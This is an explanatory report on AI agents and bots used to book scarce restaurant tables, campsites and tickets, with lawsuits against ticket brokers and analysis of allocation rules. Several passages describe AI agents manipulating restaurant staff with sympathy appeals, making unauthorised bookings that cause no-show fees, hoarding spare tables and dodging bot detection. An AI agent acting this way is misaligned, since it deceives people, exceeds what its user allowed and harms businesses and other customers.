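# AI agents as scalpers, queue-jumpers and loophole exploiters for their users

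## What counts as scalping, queue-jumping or exploiting a loophole?

An AI agent is software that runs on a language model, takes a goal from a user and pursues it on websites, by phone or in writing. People now use agents to book restaurant tables, join ticket sales, claim public benefits and search rules for ways to benefit. The user's instruction can be as short as "Get me a table on Friday, and keep trying."

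What the agent does with that sentence depends on how literally it takes "keep trying". It may check a booking site twice in the evening, find a table at half past six and take it, as a friend would. It may check every few seconds all night and take any cancelled table before a person could notice it was free. If the user hasn't chosen a restaurant, it may hold tables at three. The user may then cancel two of them on Friday afternoon, or sell them. Each of these goes only a little further than the one before, and until the sale the user has asked for nothing beyond the original sentence.

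Existing rules draw lines at odd places in this series, and they don't settle which of these acts are objectionable. OpenTable's *Terms of Use*, as they stood in July 2025, bar users from searching or monitoring the booking site with an AI assistant that the company has not authorised, so they cover every act in the series, even the friendly version. New York State's statute on restaurant reservations, in force since February 2025, covers only some sales. Weiss (2025) points out in *New York Curbs Scalping of Restaurant Reservations* that people may still resell a table, but may not list or sell one on a website or app without the restaurant's written agreement.

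### Why there is something to compete for

The goods in question are mostly underpriced, meaning that more people want them at the seller's price than can have them. Conversable Economist (2023), an economics blog, treats tickets as underpriced, however expensive they look, if an arena sells out at the official price while an active resale market runs at a much higher one. University of Michigan's *Scalping the System* (2025) adds that a resale market can also point to short supply, or to a mixture of the two. Adding a second night at the arena would narrow the gap between the official and resale prices, as would raising the official price.

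Sellers often deliberately charge less than buyers would pay. Concert promoters do so partly because they prefer a certain sell-out to the risk of asking too much, according to an article on The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. The article adds that audiences like a full house, so empty seats make a concert less enjoyable for everyone else, and that some people think tickets should go to "true fans" rather than to the richest ones. Restaurants usually charge nothing for a booking, and a steak costs the same at eight on Saturday as at half past five on Tuesday. Campsites and public swimming lessons may be cheap because the people nearby could not pay more, says Keiwan Wind, who teaches information systems at McMaster University in Canada, in an interview in *The AI in the line* (Isaacs, 2026). Public offices give out appointments free or for a fixed fee because they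 do not want money to decide who gets one.

When tickets sell for less than their resale price, the first buyers gain the difference. Suppose a hall sells 1,000 seats at $80 and each would resell at $200. The seller has chosen not to collect $120,000, and buyers could together spend up to that amount competing for the seats without losing money. Economists call this rent-seeking, which means spending effort or money to capture an existing gain without creating anything new. Buying faster software to get tickets is an example, because it adds no seats to the hall. Restaurant tables offer a similar gain. Appointment Trader, a marketplace that the entrepreneur Jonas Frey founded in 2021, let people who held tables at places such as 4 Charles Prime Rib in Manhattan sell them to the highest bidder, according to Columbia News Service's *New York Banned Reservation Resales* (2025).

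### Four ways to share out a scarce good

When demand exceeds supply, a seller can raise the price until the two match. Otherwise, the seller has to choose buyers by order of arrival, by lottery, or by need and merit.

Allocating by price rewards willingness to pay, which depends on both how much people want a thing and how much money they have. First come, first served rewards being early. Online, as Wind tells Isaacs, that has always favoured people with flexible schedules, digital literacy, fast internet and the freedom to sit at a screen at the right moment. An agent can give its user most of those advantages.

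In a lottery, only entering matters, which is its attraction, but ten entries have nearly ten times the chance of one. A fair draw therefore depends on catching false identities, which are several accounts or entries that appear to belong to different people but serve one person or firm. Sharing by need or merit favours people who meet a criterion and can prove it. Wind suggests weighing earlier unsuccessful attempts, accessibility needs and, for some goods, a local address. Scholars of public services use the term "administrative burden" for the learning, paperwork and stress involved in obtaining a service. Proof adds to this burden, and an agent that fills in forms lowers it for applicants whether or not they qualify.

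Resale replaces one of these rules with another. ArtsJournal (2013) made this point about mark-ups on tickets for the Proms, a London concert season. If the organisers keep the price low and effectively stop resale, the seats go to whoever joined the queue first. If they allow resale freely, the seats go to whoever will pay the most. Resale changes who hears the concert, but not how many people do. Organisers can stop it at some cost, as airlines do by tying each ticket to a name. A scalper who buys tickets at the low queue price and sells them to the highest bidder replaces the organiser's rule with a price and keeps the difference. Whether that is bad depends partly on whether the organiser's rule deserved protection. The Conversation also reports a respectable argument that scalping raises the total welfare of fans.

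### Scalping, hoarding, queue-jumping and loopholes

Scalping means buying a scarce good in order to resell it above the original price. The University of Michigan's account defines it by the buyer's main intention at the time of purchase. A fan who buys a ticket to attend, then falls ill and sells it at a profit, is not a scalper, although the purchase looks the same as a scalper's at the checkout.

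Hoarding means holding more reservations or items than one will use, usually because cancelling carries little penalty. It doesn't require resale, so a diner who books three tables for one Friday is hoarding even if they cancel two. Booking sites make this easy. OpenTable asks users to cancel at least 30 minutes ahead and suspends an account only after four no-shows in twelve months, though restaurants can set stricter policies. Brokers hoard on a larger scale. A manager at Double Chicken Please, a New York bar, told BNN Bloomberg (2023) that some accounts on Resy, another booking platform, were recognisable as brokers' because they had seven o'clock reservations every Friday and Saturday for several weekends in a row.

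Hoarding tables harms restaurants as well as other diners, because some hoarded tables go unsold. Resy reports in *What Restaurant Operators Wish You Knew About Reservation Fraud* that bots and brokers fail to show up four times as often as its users in general, and cancel within 24 hours twice as often. Resy markets protection against such accounts to restaurants, so it has an interest in the comparison, but one would expect people who book tables to resell them to miss or cancel more bookings.

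Queue-jumping means getting ahead of others through speed, constant monitoring or extra identities when the seller intended to give access in order of arrival. McCue (2014) profiled a clear and rather innocent case. Jason Hung, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur, had written a program that detected when Southwest Airlines released boarding positions, 24 hours before a flight, and picked the best one available while he was away from his computer. He did not hoard or resell positions, but passengers who checked in by hand ended up slightly further back in line.

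A loophole is a course of action that a rule's wording permits but its purpose does not. For example, New York's reservation statute is meant to stop the unauthorised sale of tables, but its wording covers only websites and apps. Someone who sells a Friday table to a colleague in person does, on a small scale, what the legislature wanted to stop, without breaking the statute. Loopholes differ from the other three because the person using one has, by definition, followed the rule as written. Any objection therefore has to rest on the rule's purpose, and people disagree about purposes more than about wording.

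### From harmless to illegal

Sorting conduct by its legal standing and effects helps in judging whether it is wrong and whether anyone may stop it. Conduct can be lawful and harmless, lawful but cumulatively harmful, in breach of a site's terms, or illegal. Calling it scalping, queue-jumping or exploiting a loophole doesn't settle either question.

Booking a table inside ChatGPT through an approved channel is lawful and harmless. Resy built such a channel for its US restaurants, and a diner who uses it and shows up takes one table, like any other diner.

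Cumulative harm is harm that many acts cause together, although each is lawful and does little damage alone. Complaint emails are a modest example. *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts* (Barmann, 2026) relays an unnamed restaurant executive's account of seven-paragraph emails, all alike, from diners who had to wait for a table and want an explanation, a plan to prevent it happening again and compensation. Anyone may send such an email, and a manager can answer one. Writing it used to take a diner an hour, which kept the numbers down. Now the diner can give a chatbot a one-sentence prompt, but the manager still has to read all seven paragraphs. This evidence is anecdotal, but the mechanism isn't specific to restaurants. At a public office, it can produce agentic flooding, in which AI agents sharply increase the number or complexity of requests and strain the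 service.

Breach of terms is a matter of contract between a site and its users. OpenTable allows one booking per mealtime for personal use, prohibits resale, and treats an agent's actions as those of the person using it. A site can respond to a breach by cancelling bookings or closing the account, as Resy did to one diner in August 2026. *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the diner's agent looked for one restaurant's tables "hundreds of times every hour of the day". A user can also break OpenTable's terms without harming anyone, for example by having an unauthorised assistant book a single table and then eating there.

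Some conduct is plainly illegal. The US *Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016*, or BOTS Act, prohibits people from getting round the technical controls that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or its rules on the order of purchase. The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency that enforces the Act, gives buying under fake identities to exceed a limit as one example. The Act applies to public events at venues that hold more than 200 people. Using a fake name to exceed the ticket limit for an arena show therefore violates the Act, but using one to make an extra restaurant booking does not.

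Cases at either end of this range are fairly easy to judge. The dispute over AI agents is mainly about the many cases in between, where lawful acts together cause harm or where breaking a site's terms may or may not hurt anyone.

### How an AI agent differs from a bot

Much of this conduct is older than language models. People have long used bots, automated programs that follow a fixed script, such as refreshing a page and checking out. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes bots as relatively dumb, deterministic programs with a single simple function. Somebody also had to write them. McCue reports that Hung, who wrote the airline program, was also able to build TableSweep, a free site that scanned fully booked restaurants for openings, because he was a programmer.

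An agent's user only has to describe the task. Canada's *Globe and Mail* newspaper used AI to try to secure high-demand bookings and found it remarkably easy. Wind interprets the experiment as showing how much easier this has become. In Wind's view, it doesn't show how many people do it, and there isn't yet good evidence on that.

When a script meets an unfamiliar page, it usually stops, whereas an agent can try another date, another site or the telephone. *Instinct raised $1B at $10B for an AI agent that rings restaurants* (Constantin, 2026) describes Instinct's personal agent, which has its own phone and uses it to ring businesses. Meta's Muse offers much the same service. Pattison and colleagues note that agents can also avoid the mouse and scrolling patterns that gave earlier bots away. This weakens any defence that relies on spotting machine-like behaviour.

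An agent can also try to persuade staff to give its user a table that isn't free, which a booking bot can't do. Barmann quotes Ashwin Deshmukh, co-owner of the Manhattan bistro Jean's, describing AI-written emails that appeal to the staff's sympathy, such as a request to move a table for six because someone is dying.

The abilities that let agents scalp also make them useful to people who don't want to scalp anything. Pattison and colleagues argue that a person who is entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an authorised agent, and that agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that the wealthy get from assistants and brokers. Booking sites already let human assistants book for others. OpenTable, for example, runs programmes through which concierges and administrative assistants may make several bookings at once. The argument is strongest when an agent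 does what its user could have done by hand, and weaker when it runs a search hundreds of times an hour, which no user could do. It also concerns one user at a time, and barely addresses what happens when ten thousand agents try to book the same forty tables.

Wind suggests asking whom an agent is acting for, how much one person or firm is acquiring, and whether the automation assists someone or gets round the rules of fair access. Detecting that a visitor is a machine doesn't answer any of these questions. Wind also expects an arms race, in which people adopt agents because others have them.

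Sellers can reduce the problem by changing how they allocate what they sell. Where they don't, someone has to decide which requests go too far. Developers can read a user's instructions and train their agents to refuse some requests, but they can't see what rival companies' agents are doing on the same site. Platforms see all the traffic on their own sites but often can't tell who is behind an account. Legislators can bind both developers and platforms, but people will look for loopholes in the laws they write. Which of them should draw the line is still an open question, as is where it should fall between booking one restaurant table for Friday and booking two to resell.

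## What did ticket and sneaker bots do to their markets?

People resold tickets at a profit long before they could automate the buying. The Beachwood Reporter quotes an 1856 *New York Times* complaint about speculators "thrusting reserved seats in your face". It also describes resellers in the mid-1990s who paid homeless people in Austin, Texas, $50 to wait overnight for Bruce Springsteen tickets. To get more tickets than one customer could buy, a reseller had to pay more people to stand in line. Once box offices moved online, resellers could use a program instead and run a copy of it for every account.

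The resale business that grew out of this involves four jobs. Resellers watch for tickets or shoes going on sale and guess which will resell for more. They buy those items before the public does. Because sellers usually limit each customer to a few items, they spread the purchases over many accounts. They then resell the goods, which requires a marketplace and enough money to hold stock for months. Bots took over the watching and buying early on, since a script can watch continuously and complete a checkout page faster than a person can.

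One bot bought 1,012 tickets to a U2 concert at Madison Square Garden in a minute, according to *Obstructed View*, the New York Attorney General's 2016 report on ticketing. The investigators also found that bots were only part of the reason fans missed out. For many top shows, more than half the tickets never reached the general sale, because the industry held them back for insiders or sold them in presales.

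Congress passed the BOTS Act later that year, and the first cases under it came in 2021. By then speed was only part of the method. The Justice Department alleged that the defendants used bots to fool tests meant to block them, opened accounts in the names of relatives, friends and invented people, and paid with hundreds of credit cards. According to one complaint, the defendants in that case had already promised not to use bots to get around security measures for events in New York.

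### The case against REPS

The largest set of figures comes from a lawsuit that the Justice Department, working with the FTC, filed on 15 October 2026 against REPS and Company, a San Diego ticket broker, and three of its executives. The department alleges that REPS got round purchase limits at 83,000 or more events, spent more than $1.3 billion on 18.5 million tickets and made nearly $121 million by reselling them (Alston, 2026, *Broker Sued for Allegedly Buying 18.5 Million Concert Tickets for Resale Purposes*, summarising the department's release). The purchases go back to 2022, according to *Ticket Broker Used 1,300 Accounts to Make $833K Off One Beyoncé Concert* (Giacomazzo, 2026).

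These figures are allegations from the complaint, which the government intends to prove. WSOC-TV's *US government tries to crack down on alleged resale ticket schemes* (2026) reported that REPS had not responded publicly by 17 October. ROMBO Magazine's *Justice Department Sues San Diego Ticket Broker Over 18.5 Million Tickets* (2026) argues that the case depends on whether the government can show that REPS controlled the accounts.

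If the totals are right, REPS paid about $70 for an average ticket and made about $6.50 on it, a return of roughly 9%. That is a thin margin for a business that people associate with enormous mark-ups. The estimate uses two totals that prosecutors state as minimums, and it is unclear from press accounts whether the profit was calculated after marketplace fees, wages and unsold tickets.

REPS allegedly made far more on some shows than its overall average of $6.50 a ticket. ROMBO Magazine reports two examples from the complaint. REPS allegedly bought 7,624 tickets for a Beyoncé concert in Kansas City in October 2023 and made $833,323, or $109 a ticket. It also allegedly bought 5,430 tickets, close to a third of the amphitheatre's capacity, for a Pitbull concert near Syracuse, New York, in September 2024 and made $120,109, or $22 a ticket. For the overall average to be as low as $6.50, a large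 share of the other tickets must have earned very little or lost money.

ROMBO Magazine therefore compares REPS to an inventory operation. Such a broker buys in bulk, expects to lose money on some events and relies on a few whose tickets resell for much more. This makes the business sensitive to the original price. If promoters had charged 10% more for every ticket and resale prices had not changed, the average profit would have disappeared, although REPS would presumably have bought fewer tickets and chosen them more carefully.

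Other cases also suggest a wide gap between what brokers pay for tickets and what they charge. In July 2026, the FTC sued Elite Events, a Georgia broker that also traded as Smart Scalpers. In its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026), the FTC alleges a profit of over $3.5 million on 86,869 tickets. Elite Events and its operators agreed to pay $300,000 to settle, less than a tenth of the alleged profit. The FTC has also sued Key Investment Group, a broker that allegedly bought 2,280 tickets to Taylor Swift's Eras Tour for around $745,000 and resold them for close to $1.9 million, according to RouteNote, a music distribution company.

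| Alleged purchases | Tickets | Alleged profit | Profit per ticket | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPS, all events | 18.5 million | at least $120.8 million | about $6.50 | ROMBO Magazine |
| REPS, Pitbull, Syracuse | 5,430 | $120,109 | about $22 | ROMBO Magazine |
| Elite Events, events over the limit | 86,869 | over $3.5 million | about $40 | FTC |
| REPS, Beyoncé, Kansas City | 7,624 | $833,323 | about $109 | ROMBO Magazine |
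| Key Investment Group, Eras Tour | 2,280 | about $1.2 million | over $500 | RouteNote |

The individual shows that make headlines are a poor guide to ticket resale as a whole. Key Investment Group allegedly spent nearly $57 million on 379,776 tickets in just over a year, and the FTC puts its revenue from the tickets it resold at about $64 million. That is about 12% more than it spent, before fees, even if the tickets it didn't resell were worthless.

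### Why purchase limits failed

The limit for the Beyoncé concert was between four and eight tickets. Prosecutors say REPS used at least 1,300 accounts, an average of just under six tickets each. At the Pitbull concert, about 700 accounts bought an average of just under eight tickets each. The average account therefore bought about as many tickets as one customer might, so Ticketmaster could have caught the breach only by working out that one firm was behind all the accounts. Its purchase policy required each account to belong to a unique individual, as the FTC notes in the Elite Events complaint.

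The same figures show how a ticket limit affects a reseller. Each Beyoncé account brought in about $640 for one night, so it was worth spending up to that much to set up and run another. The Pitbull accounts brought in about $170 each. A broker can also spread the cost of an account by reusing it for later shows. A limit of eight tickets per account therefore stops a reseller only if another false identity costs more than eight tickets earn. Otherwise, the limit adds a small expense for professional resellers while still stopping a fan who wants a ninth ticket.

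Presales have the same weakness. Metallica's May 2025 concert at Virginia Tech had separate presales for fan club members and enrolled students, each with its own limit. The FTC alleges that Elite Events used over 75 accounts to buy 277 tickets to the show, 113 of them in the first two days of the presale. The organisers meant to reward loyalty, but a broker could qualify by acquiring an eligible account.

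### Bots and hired buyers

News reports usually call these bot cases. WSOC-TV writes of "thousands of accounts, or bots", equating the two, and Alston also describes REPS as using bots. But the details that have come out of the complaint are mostly about people. According to Stereogum's *DOJ Sues Scalper For Illegally Buying 18.5M Tickets* (2026), REPS allegedly hired ticket buyers in the Philippines and concealed where they were connecting from. Giacomazzo adds that the company wrote an internal troubleshooting guide, the "Error Bible", to help staff when Ticketmaster's site blocked a purchase.

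Elite Events worked in a similar way, recruiting buyers it called "pullers". In November 2024 its chief operations officer emailed more than fifty employees and agents about a Tate McRae concert in Cleveland, telling them to "buy all we can" and to use a new account if they had already bought tickets to the show. The FTC alleges that the company also used software to get round the sellers' controls, but it seems to have relied mainly on people with accounts. The Banner reports that Key Investment Group denies using bots. The company says that it buys through ordinary web browsers and that the FTC wrongly equates this with using unlawful software, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Sues Ticket Reseller Key Investment Group, Alleging Illegal Tactics*.

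*“Yikes”: Internal emails reveal Ticketmaster helped scalpers jack up prices* quotes a 2018 email in which a Ticketmaster engineer compared a man who hires 1,000 college students to buy eight tickets each with one who creates 1,000 fake accounts and does the same. Each ends up with 8,000 tickets to resell. Ticketmaster called the first a legitimate broker, but the engineer pointed out that the method matters little to anyone else. Fans can't tell the two apart, and both leave them the same number of seats.

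Automation and hired labour are substitutes. When a site becomes good at spotting scripts, a reseller can hire people instead, as resellers did on the pavement in Austin. Sellers that only try to detect machines leave that option open.

### Sellers that profit from resale

Ticket sellers can have a financial reason to tolerate scalpers. In a complaint against Live Nation and its subsidiary Ticketmaster, the FTC (2025) alleges that Ticketmaster can collect fees up to three times on one ticket: from the broker who buys it, from the same broker when it resells the ticket on Ticketmaster's marketplace, and from the fan who buys it there. Ticketmaster charged $3.7 billion in fees on resale tickets from 2019 through 2024. The complaint quotes an email in which a senior executive said that the companies "turn a blind eye as a matter of policy" when brokers exceed ticket limits.

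In 2018, Ticketmaster found that five of these brokers controlled 6,345 accounts and held more than 246,000 tickets to nearly 2,600 events, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Live Nation and Ticketmaster sued by FTC*. The National Law Review reports that Live Nation and Ticketmaster have previously said they comply with the law and have pointed to their spending on anti-fraud technology. They may have blocked many bots while still tolerating the brokers who were their best customers.

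If the FTC is right, scalping changed the ticket market in a way that outlasts any particular bot, by giving Ticketmaster income from the resale it was supposed to police. Artists, who set the ticket limits and expected Ticketmaster to enforce them, lost some control over who could attend their shows and at what price.

### Sneakers and other scarce goods

Hobbyists played a much larger part in the sneaker market. Nike, Adidas and the shops that carry their shoes release some models in small numbers and price them below what collectors will pay, because selling out in minutes draws attention to the brand. If a $200 pair resells for $300, a teenager can make up to $100 on one pair or $1,000 on ten.

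Few of these buyers could write a bot, so programmers sold or rented bots to them. Developers often limited the number of licences, because a bot gives less of an advantage when every rival has it. The licences then resold above their original price. Hobbyists also paid monthly fees to join "cook groups", private chat groups that share release dates, tips on using bots and guesses about which shoes will resell well. ("Cooking" is slang for getting the shoes.) Sellers of bots and memberships earned money whether or not their customers got any shoes.

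Sellers responded with limits, commonly one pair per customer, and with draws, which Nike runs through its SNKRS app. Because extra entries help in a draw and a fast checkout doesn't, bot developers turned to entering many times under many accounts, much as ticket brokers moved from speed to false identities.

The same tools work on anything scarce that buyers can resell. Resellers used them on game consoles and graphics cards during the shortages of 2020 and 2021, and the technology site BGR reported in August 2026 on scalper bots at a computer memory retailer. A retailer losing its memory stock to resellers can raise the price with less to lose than a band, because memory makers, unlike bands, don't need to fill a venue.

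### How good are the figures?

Live Nation said that Ticketmaster was blocking 566 million bot attacks a day in late 2025, 15 times as many as three years earlier. The company published the figure in a statement arguing for tighter resale laws, without explaining what it counts as one attack, so a single bot that refreshes a page all night might count once or thousands of times.

Whatever the unit is, Ticketmaster's figure of 566 million counts blocked attacks. It leaves out the tickets that bots obtained, which are what matter to fans, so a seller with excellent defences and one losing half its tickets to bots could both report the same figure. REPS, one of the largest operations the government has described, allegedly bought about 10,000 tickets a day on average. Ticketmaster's count of blocked attacks is some 50,000 times higher.

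Live Nation also said that Ticketmaster receives 25 million attempts to open an account every day and rejects 99.7% of them as bots or fakes, which leaves 75,000 new accounts a day. The company doesn't estimate how many of those are fake, or how many real people it turned away. Even a tiny error rate is enough to supply a broker, since the 1,300 accounts in the Beyoncé case would be less than 2% of one day's successful sign-ups.

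Traffic during a popular sale is just as hard to interpret. Billions of requests overwhelmed Ticketmaster's site when Eras Tour tickets went on sale, and the company cancelled the planned sale to the general public. The requests came from fans, bots and resellers, according to Insurance Journal's *FTC Says Live Nation, Ticketmaster Joined With Ticket Brokers to Exploit Fans* (2025). A fan who keeps refreshing a frozen page can generate dozens of requests.

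Companies that sell bot detection publish similar counts, and they also benefit from large ones. Law enforcement figures are better in one respect, because they describe tickets that a named firm allegedly bought, but they are biased because prosecutors choose the worst offenders and then the worst examples. In the Elite Events complaint, the FTC alleges that the company often charged 100% to 500% above the original price, but it puts the usual mark-up for a Benson Boone concert in Arkansas at about 30%. New York's 2016 investigation found an average broker mark-up of 49%, which may be closer to the typical case, though it is ten years old and covers one state.

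None of these sources gives the share of all tickets that bots buy. Calculating it would require linking accounts to the people behind them and then to resale listings. Ticketmaster holds much of that information, as its 2018 review of five brokers suggests. A comparison in Live Nation's statement comes closer to measuring results. On Billie Eilish's 2025 tour, buyers transferred 5% of full orders to someone else in states where the artist could limit resale to the original price, and 40% in states whose laws prevented this. But the comparison covers only one tour, and some of those transfers were surely gifts or tickets for friends.

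The harm to fans is also less certain than the purchases. In the REPS complaint, as quoted by Stereogum, the government says that consumers "may have been able to purchase those tickets" at lower prices. Without REPS, fans would still have had to compete for each ticket with one another and with other brokers.

### What carries over to AI agents

An AI agent can do much of the work for which Elite Events needed pullers and REPS needed staff with a troubleshooting guide. That would make each account cheaper to run, so brokers could find it worth buying tickets to events that now earn them too little. The agent wouldn't by itself supply the accounts, names and payment cards, so sellers could still defend themselves by making false identities expensive to obtain.

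Sellers should also expect resellers to find another way to compete after each fix. Tests for bots led resellers to hire humans, and draws led them to submit more entries.

The Eras Tour sale showed that requests can bring down a ticket sale whether they come from brokers or fans, and whether or not they end in a purchase. If every fan has an agent that constantly checks the page, the site will have to handle traffic on the scale of a bot attack, even if each fan wants only two seats.

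Other parts of this history depend on professional resellers. REPS allegedly tied up more than $1.3 billion in tickets, only because it expected to sell them for more. It would stop buying if the resale profit disappeared, so higher original prices or limits on resale could hurt it badly. The government can also sue this single company over 18.5 million tickets.

A fan who uses an agent to buy two seats and then goes to the concert has no tickets to resell and no profit to lose. The ticket limit works on this fan, who has one account and wants two seats, but a resale ban doesn't. The agents of 100,000 such fans could still freeze the site and push people who queue by hand to the back of the line.

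## What happened when diners and campers got their own agents?

In August 2026, Resy suspended the account of JC Bahr-de Stefano, an investor at the venture capital firm Better Tomorrow Ventures. Bahr-de Stefano wanted a table at 4 Charles Prime Rib and had set an AI tool to watch the booking site for openings. At one point the tool was sending about 200 requests an hour, which Resy judged abnormal, according to 曾 (2026) in *AI開始替消費者搶餐廳訂位 餐飲業者得先整理自己的訂位流程*, an article that promotes a Taiwanese booking service to restaurants. 曾 describes the suspension as temporary, but Jackson, who links to a CNN report of 23 September, calls it a ban.

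Two hundred requests an hour is one every 18 seconds, which is slow for a machine. A person could refresh a page that often for ten minutes, but not all night. If another diner cancels at a random moment, an agent that checks every 18 seconds will see the free table after about nine seconds on average, while someone who checks once an hour will see it after half an hour, if it is still there. Resy also offers "Notify" alerts, and Columbia News Service describes New Yorkers setting them more often than alarms. A diner who gets an alert that a table has opened still has to notice it and book before anyone else does.

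Bahr-de Stefano was reportedly a customer trying to get dinner, whereas restaurants that complained about bots a few years earlier mostly had resellers in mind. Bloomberg News' *Restaurant Owners Are Fed Up With Reservation-Hoarding Bots* (2023) reports that tables at Don Angie, an Italian-American restaurant in Manhattan, rarely appeared on Resy at the official release time, while people bid up to $125 for them on Appointment Trader. Staff at the bar Double Chicken Please had learned to look for jumbled email addresses, disconnected phone numbers and invalid credit cards. Those signs wouldn't have helped Resy here, because an investor booking dinner is likely to have a real name, a working phone and a valid card. The rate of requests gave the agent away, and one that checked every ten minutes would have been much harder to spot.

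People at Resy told the *Guardian* that the company had blocked several accounts that used bots to book 4 Charles, according to *الذكاء الاصطناعي يعيد المطاعم إلى الوراء!* (2026), a report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Some of those accounts may have belonged to resellers.

### What it takes to send an agent

Jason Hung had to program his restaurant scanner himself, but Never Enough's *Never call a restaurant again* describes an agent that the blogger built in ten minutes with Lindy, an agent-building service. The blogger texts the agent a restaurant's name, a time and the number of guests, and it calls the restaurant. It can discuss allergies, accept another time and send a calendar invitation.

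Most users no longer have to build anything. *ChatGPT can book restaurant reservations for you* (Komando, 2026) explains to a general audience how to have the chatbot find a table, book it or join a waiting list on Yelp, and warns of a catch with cancellations. *I use ChatGPT to do all of my restaurant bookings*, in Tom's Guide, describes handing over the whole chore, mainly to avoid spending evenings looking for somewhere that suits everyone and has a table free. This is an ordinary use of an assistant and need not involve a scarce table.

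Jackson expects that a diner would need a premium subscription to search for a scarce table as heavily as Bahr-de Stefano did. An agent that checks a site 200 times an hour, around the clock, makes 4,800 checks a day. If the language model handled every check at a tenth of a cent, the bill would be $4.80 a day, which is small compared with the price of a steak dinner. The agent could also write a short script to check the site and use the language model only when a table appears, which would cost almost nothing.

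Some tools watch for openings as a standard feature. *Restaurant Reservations*, a guide to one personal agent, lists "sniping", or booking automatically when a slot opens, for the reservation services Resy, Tock and SevenRooms. On OpenTable, the agent can only prepare a link, and the user has to confirm the booking.

Far more people can now use an agent than could write a bot. Al Bayan reports that Americans have downloaded Meta's assistant Muse millions of times. That figure counts everyone who could ask Muse to book a table, including people who only use it to shop or plan a trip.

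### The *Globe and Mail* experiment

Besides restaurant tables, people compete online for campsites, concert tickets and children's swimming lessons. Many Canadians set their clocks for the moment these become available, Isaacs writes, and those who miss it may have to wait until the next season or year. The *Globe and Mail* had AI wait for a high-demand booking, and it secured one as soon as it became available. One newspaper's success doesn't show how often an agent would fail, or whether a reporter clicking at the same moment would have got the booking anyway.

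When a park releases its campsites, thousands of people may try to book at once, and an agent can help a camper by acting a few seconds faster. After that, it can keep watching for cancellations, which continue throughout the season because campers often book months ahead and then change their plans. Services such as Campnab have long texted subscribers when a site is cancelled, but the camper had to be near a phone and book quickly, which limited how many cancelled sites one person could catch. An agent that can complete the booking removes that limit.

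### Do fast sell-outs prove that agents are at work?

On a Monday in November 2026, Barmann tried to book a table at Julius' Castle, a San Francisco restaurant that had reopened after a long closure, as soon as OpenTable released its reservations. Every slot Barmann chose returned an error saying it was no longer available. A month of reservations was gone within about 90 seconds, and Barmann found it hard to believe that people had made them all by hand.

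People could have booked every table without software. Suppose a restaurant releases 60 bookings a night for 25 nights, or 1,500 in total. If 3,000 people are waiting at noon and half of them finish booking within 90 seconds, the month sells out. A famous restaurant reopening after years of closure could plausibly attract that many people. The error messages don't show whether software took the tables, because a diner would see the same message after losing a table to a faster person.

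Barmann also quotes people who missed out on a one-night pizza event in San Francisco by the New York chef Anthony Mangieri. One commenter had a table for two in the checkout and saw everything disappear within two seconds. People could have booked the tables that quickly without bots, because the two seconds began when the commenter reached the checkout, and by then others had also had time to choose a table.

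Even when software took the tables, it may not have belonged to diners. Tables were already vanishing from Don Angie in 2022, before ordinary people had agents that could book, and its co-owner Angie Rito blamed resellers' bots. When a month of tables is booked in 90 seconds, the bookings could have come from a crowd of people, resellers, diners' agents or some mixture of the three.

OpenTable could investigate this with its own records. A person needs several seconds to pick a time and confirm, so a cluster of bookings completed in the first second would suggest automation, while a steady stream over a minute and a half would look more like a crowd of people. The names on the bookings and any later cancellations would help separate resellers from diners.

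Nobody has measured what share of bookings agents make. Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) reports that no one has published comprehensive figures on the disruption to British restaurants. A platform can count bookings that arrive through a channel it has approved, such as Resy's in ChatGPT, but bookings that an agent makes through its user's browser and account are much harder to count because they look like ones the user made.

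The evidence therefore consists mostly of anecdotes, and there are fewer of them than the number of articles suggests. Business Quarter and Al Bayan both rely on the same *Guardian* report about British restaurants. Barmann's quotations from New York restaurateurs come from an article in the food publication Grub Street, one of whose contributors, Elizabeth Gunn, also discussed the subject on the radio in WNYC's *Is AI making people act weird at restaurants?*

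### What restaurants say about AI bookings

Amanda Signorelli, co-owner of Golden Steer in New York, told Grub Street that AI bookings are the most likely to be canceled and the most prone to error. Her example, as Barmann relays it, is a table for five booked for a party of two. Such a mistake costs a restaurant money even if the diners arrive, because three seats stay empty.

Signorelli has seen many more bookings than any reporter, but can judge only those that the restaurant recognised as AI bookings. A strange error would make staff suspect an agent, but if an agent books the right table under the user's name and the user turns up, they may count it as an ordinary booking. This would make AI bookings look worse than they are. Signorelli could still be right about the cancellations, but to check, a platform would have to compare bookings that it knows came from agents with others for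 the same restaurant and hour.

Agents also make bookings their users never wanted. Instinct's assistant made unauthorised reservations, ran up a $200 no-show fee at a restaurant and got users banned from platforms, according to Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026). A table left empty by such an error does the same damage as one a broker failed to resell, although nobody was trying to gain from it.

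Cancellation fees should work better on these users than on scalpers. In 2023, Double Chicken Please often couldn't collect its $20 fee because the cards behind suspicious bookings were invalid. A diner who lets an agent use a genuine card can't avoid the charge that way. But Barmann reports that some customers now respond to a fee with a multi-page email, written as if by a lawyer, in which they question whether the fee is legal and demand a refund. If a manager spends half an hour dealing with one, that time may be worth more than the $20.

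New York restaurateurs have begun using AI themselves to fight chatbot-written complaints and refund demands, according to אדלסון (2026) in *מתווכחים על ארוחה שאף אחד מהם לא טעם*, a report for the Israeli news site ynet.

### How free cancellation turns a cautious agent into a hoarder

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Make sure the four of us have somewhere good to eat on Friday." The friends haven't agreed on a neighbourhood, and one of them may not come. The agent's safest option is to book several tables now and cancel the spare ones later. The user asked for only one dinner and may not think of this as hoarding.

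People can do the same, but it takes effort. An extra reservation is worth making if the chance that the group will want it, multiplied by how much better it would be than the alternative, exceeds the cost of booking, tracking and cancelling it. Suppose the right table on Friday is worth $30 more to the group than another. A second reservation with a one-in-five chance of being the right one is then worth $6, and a third with a one-in-ten chance is worth $3. If each extra reservation takes 15 minutes of work and the person values their time at $20 an hour, it costs them $5, so they will make the second but not the third.

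An agent may do the work for a few cents. The third reservation then becomes worthwhile, and so does one with a one-in-a-hundred chance, which is worth 30 cents. The user wants the same things as before, but the agent removes the effort of booking and cancelling that used to keep people from holding too many tables.

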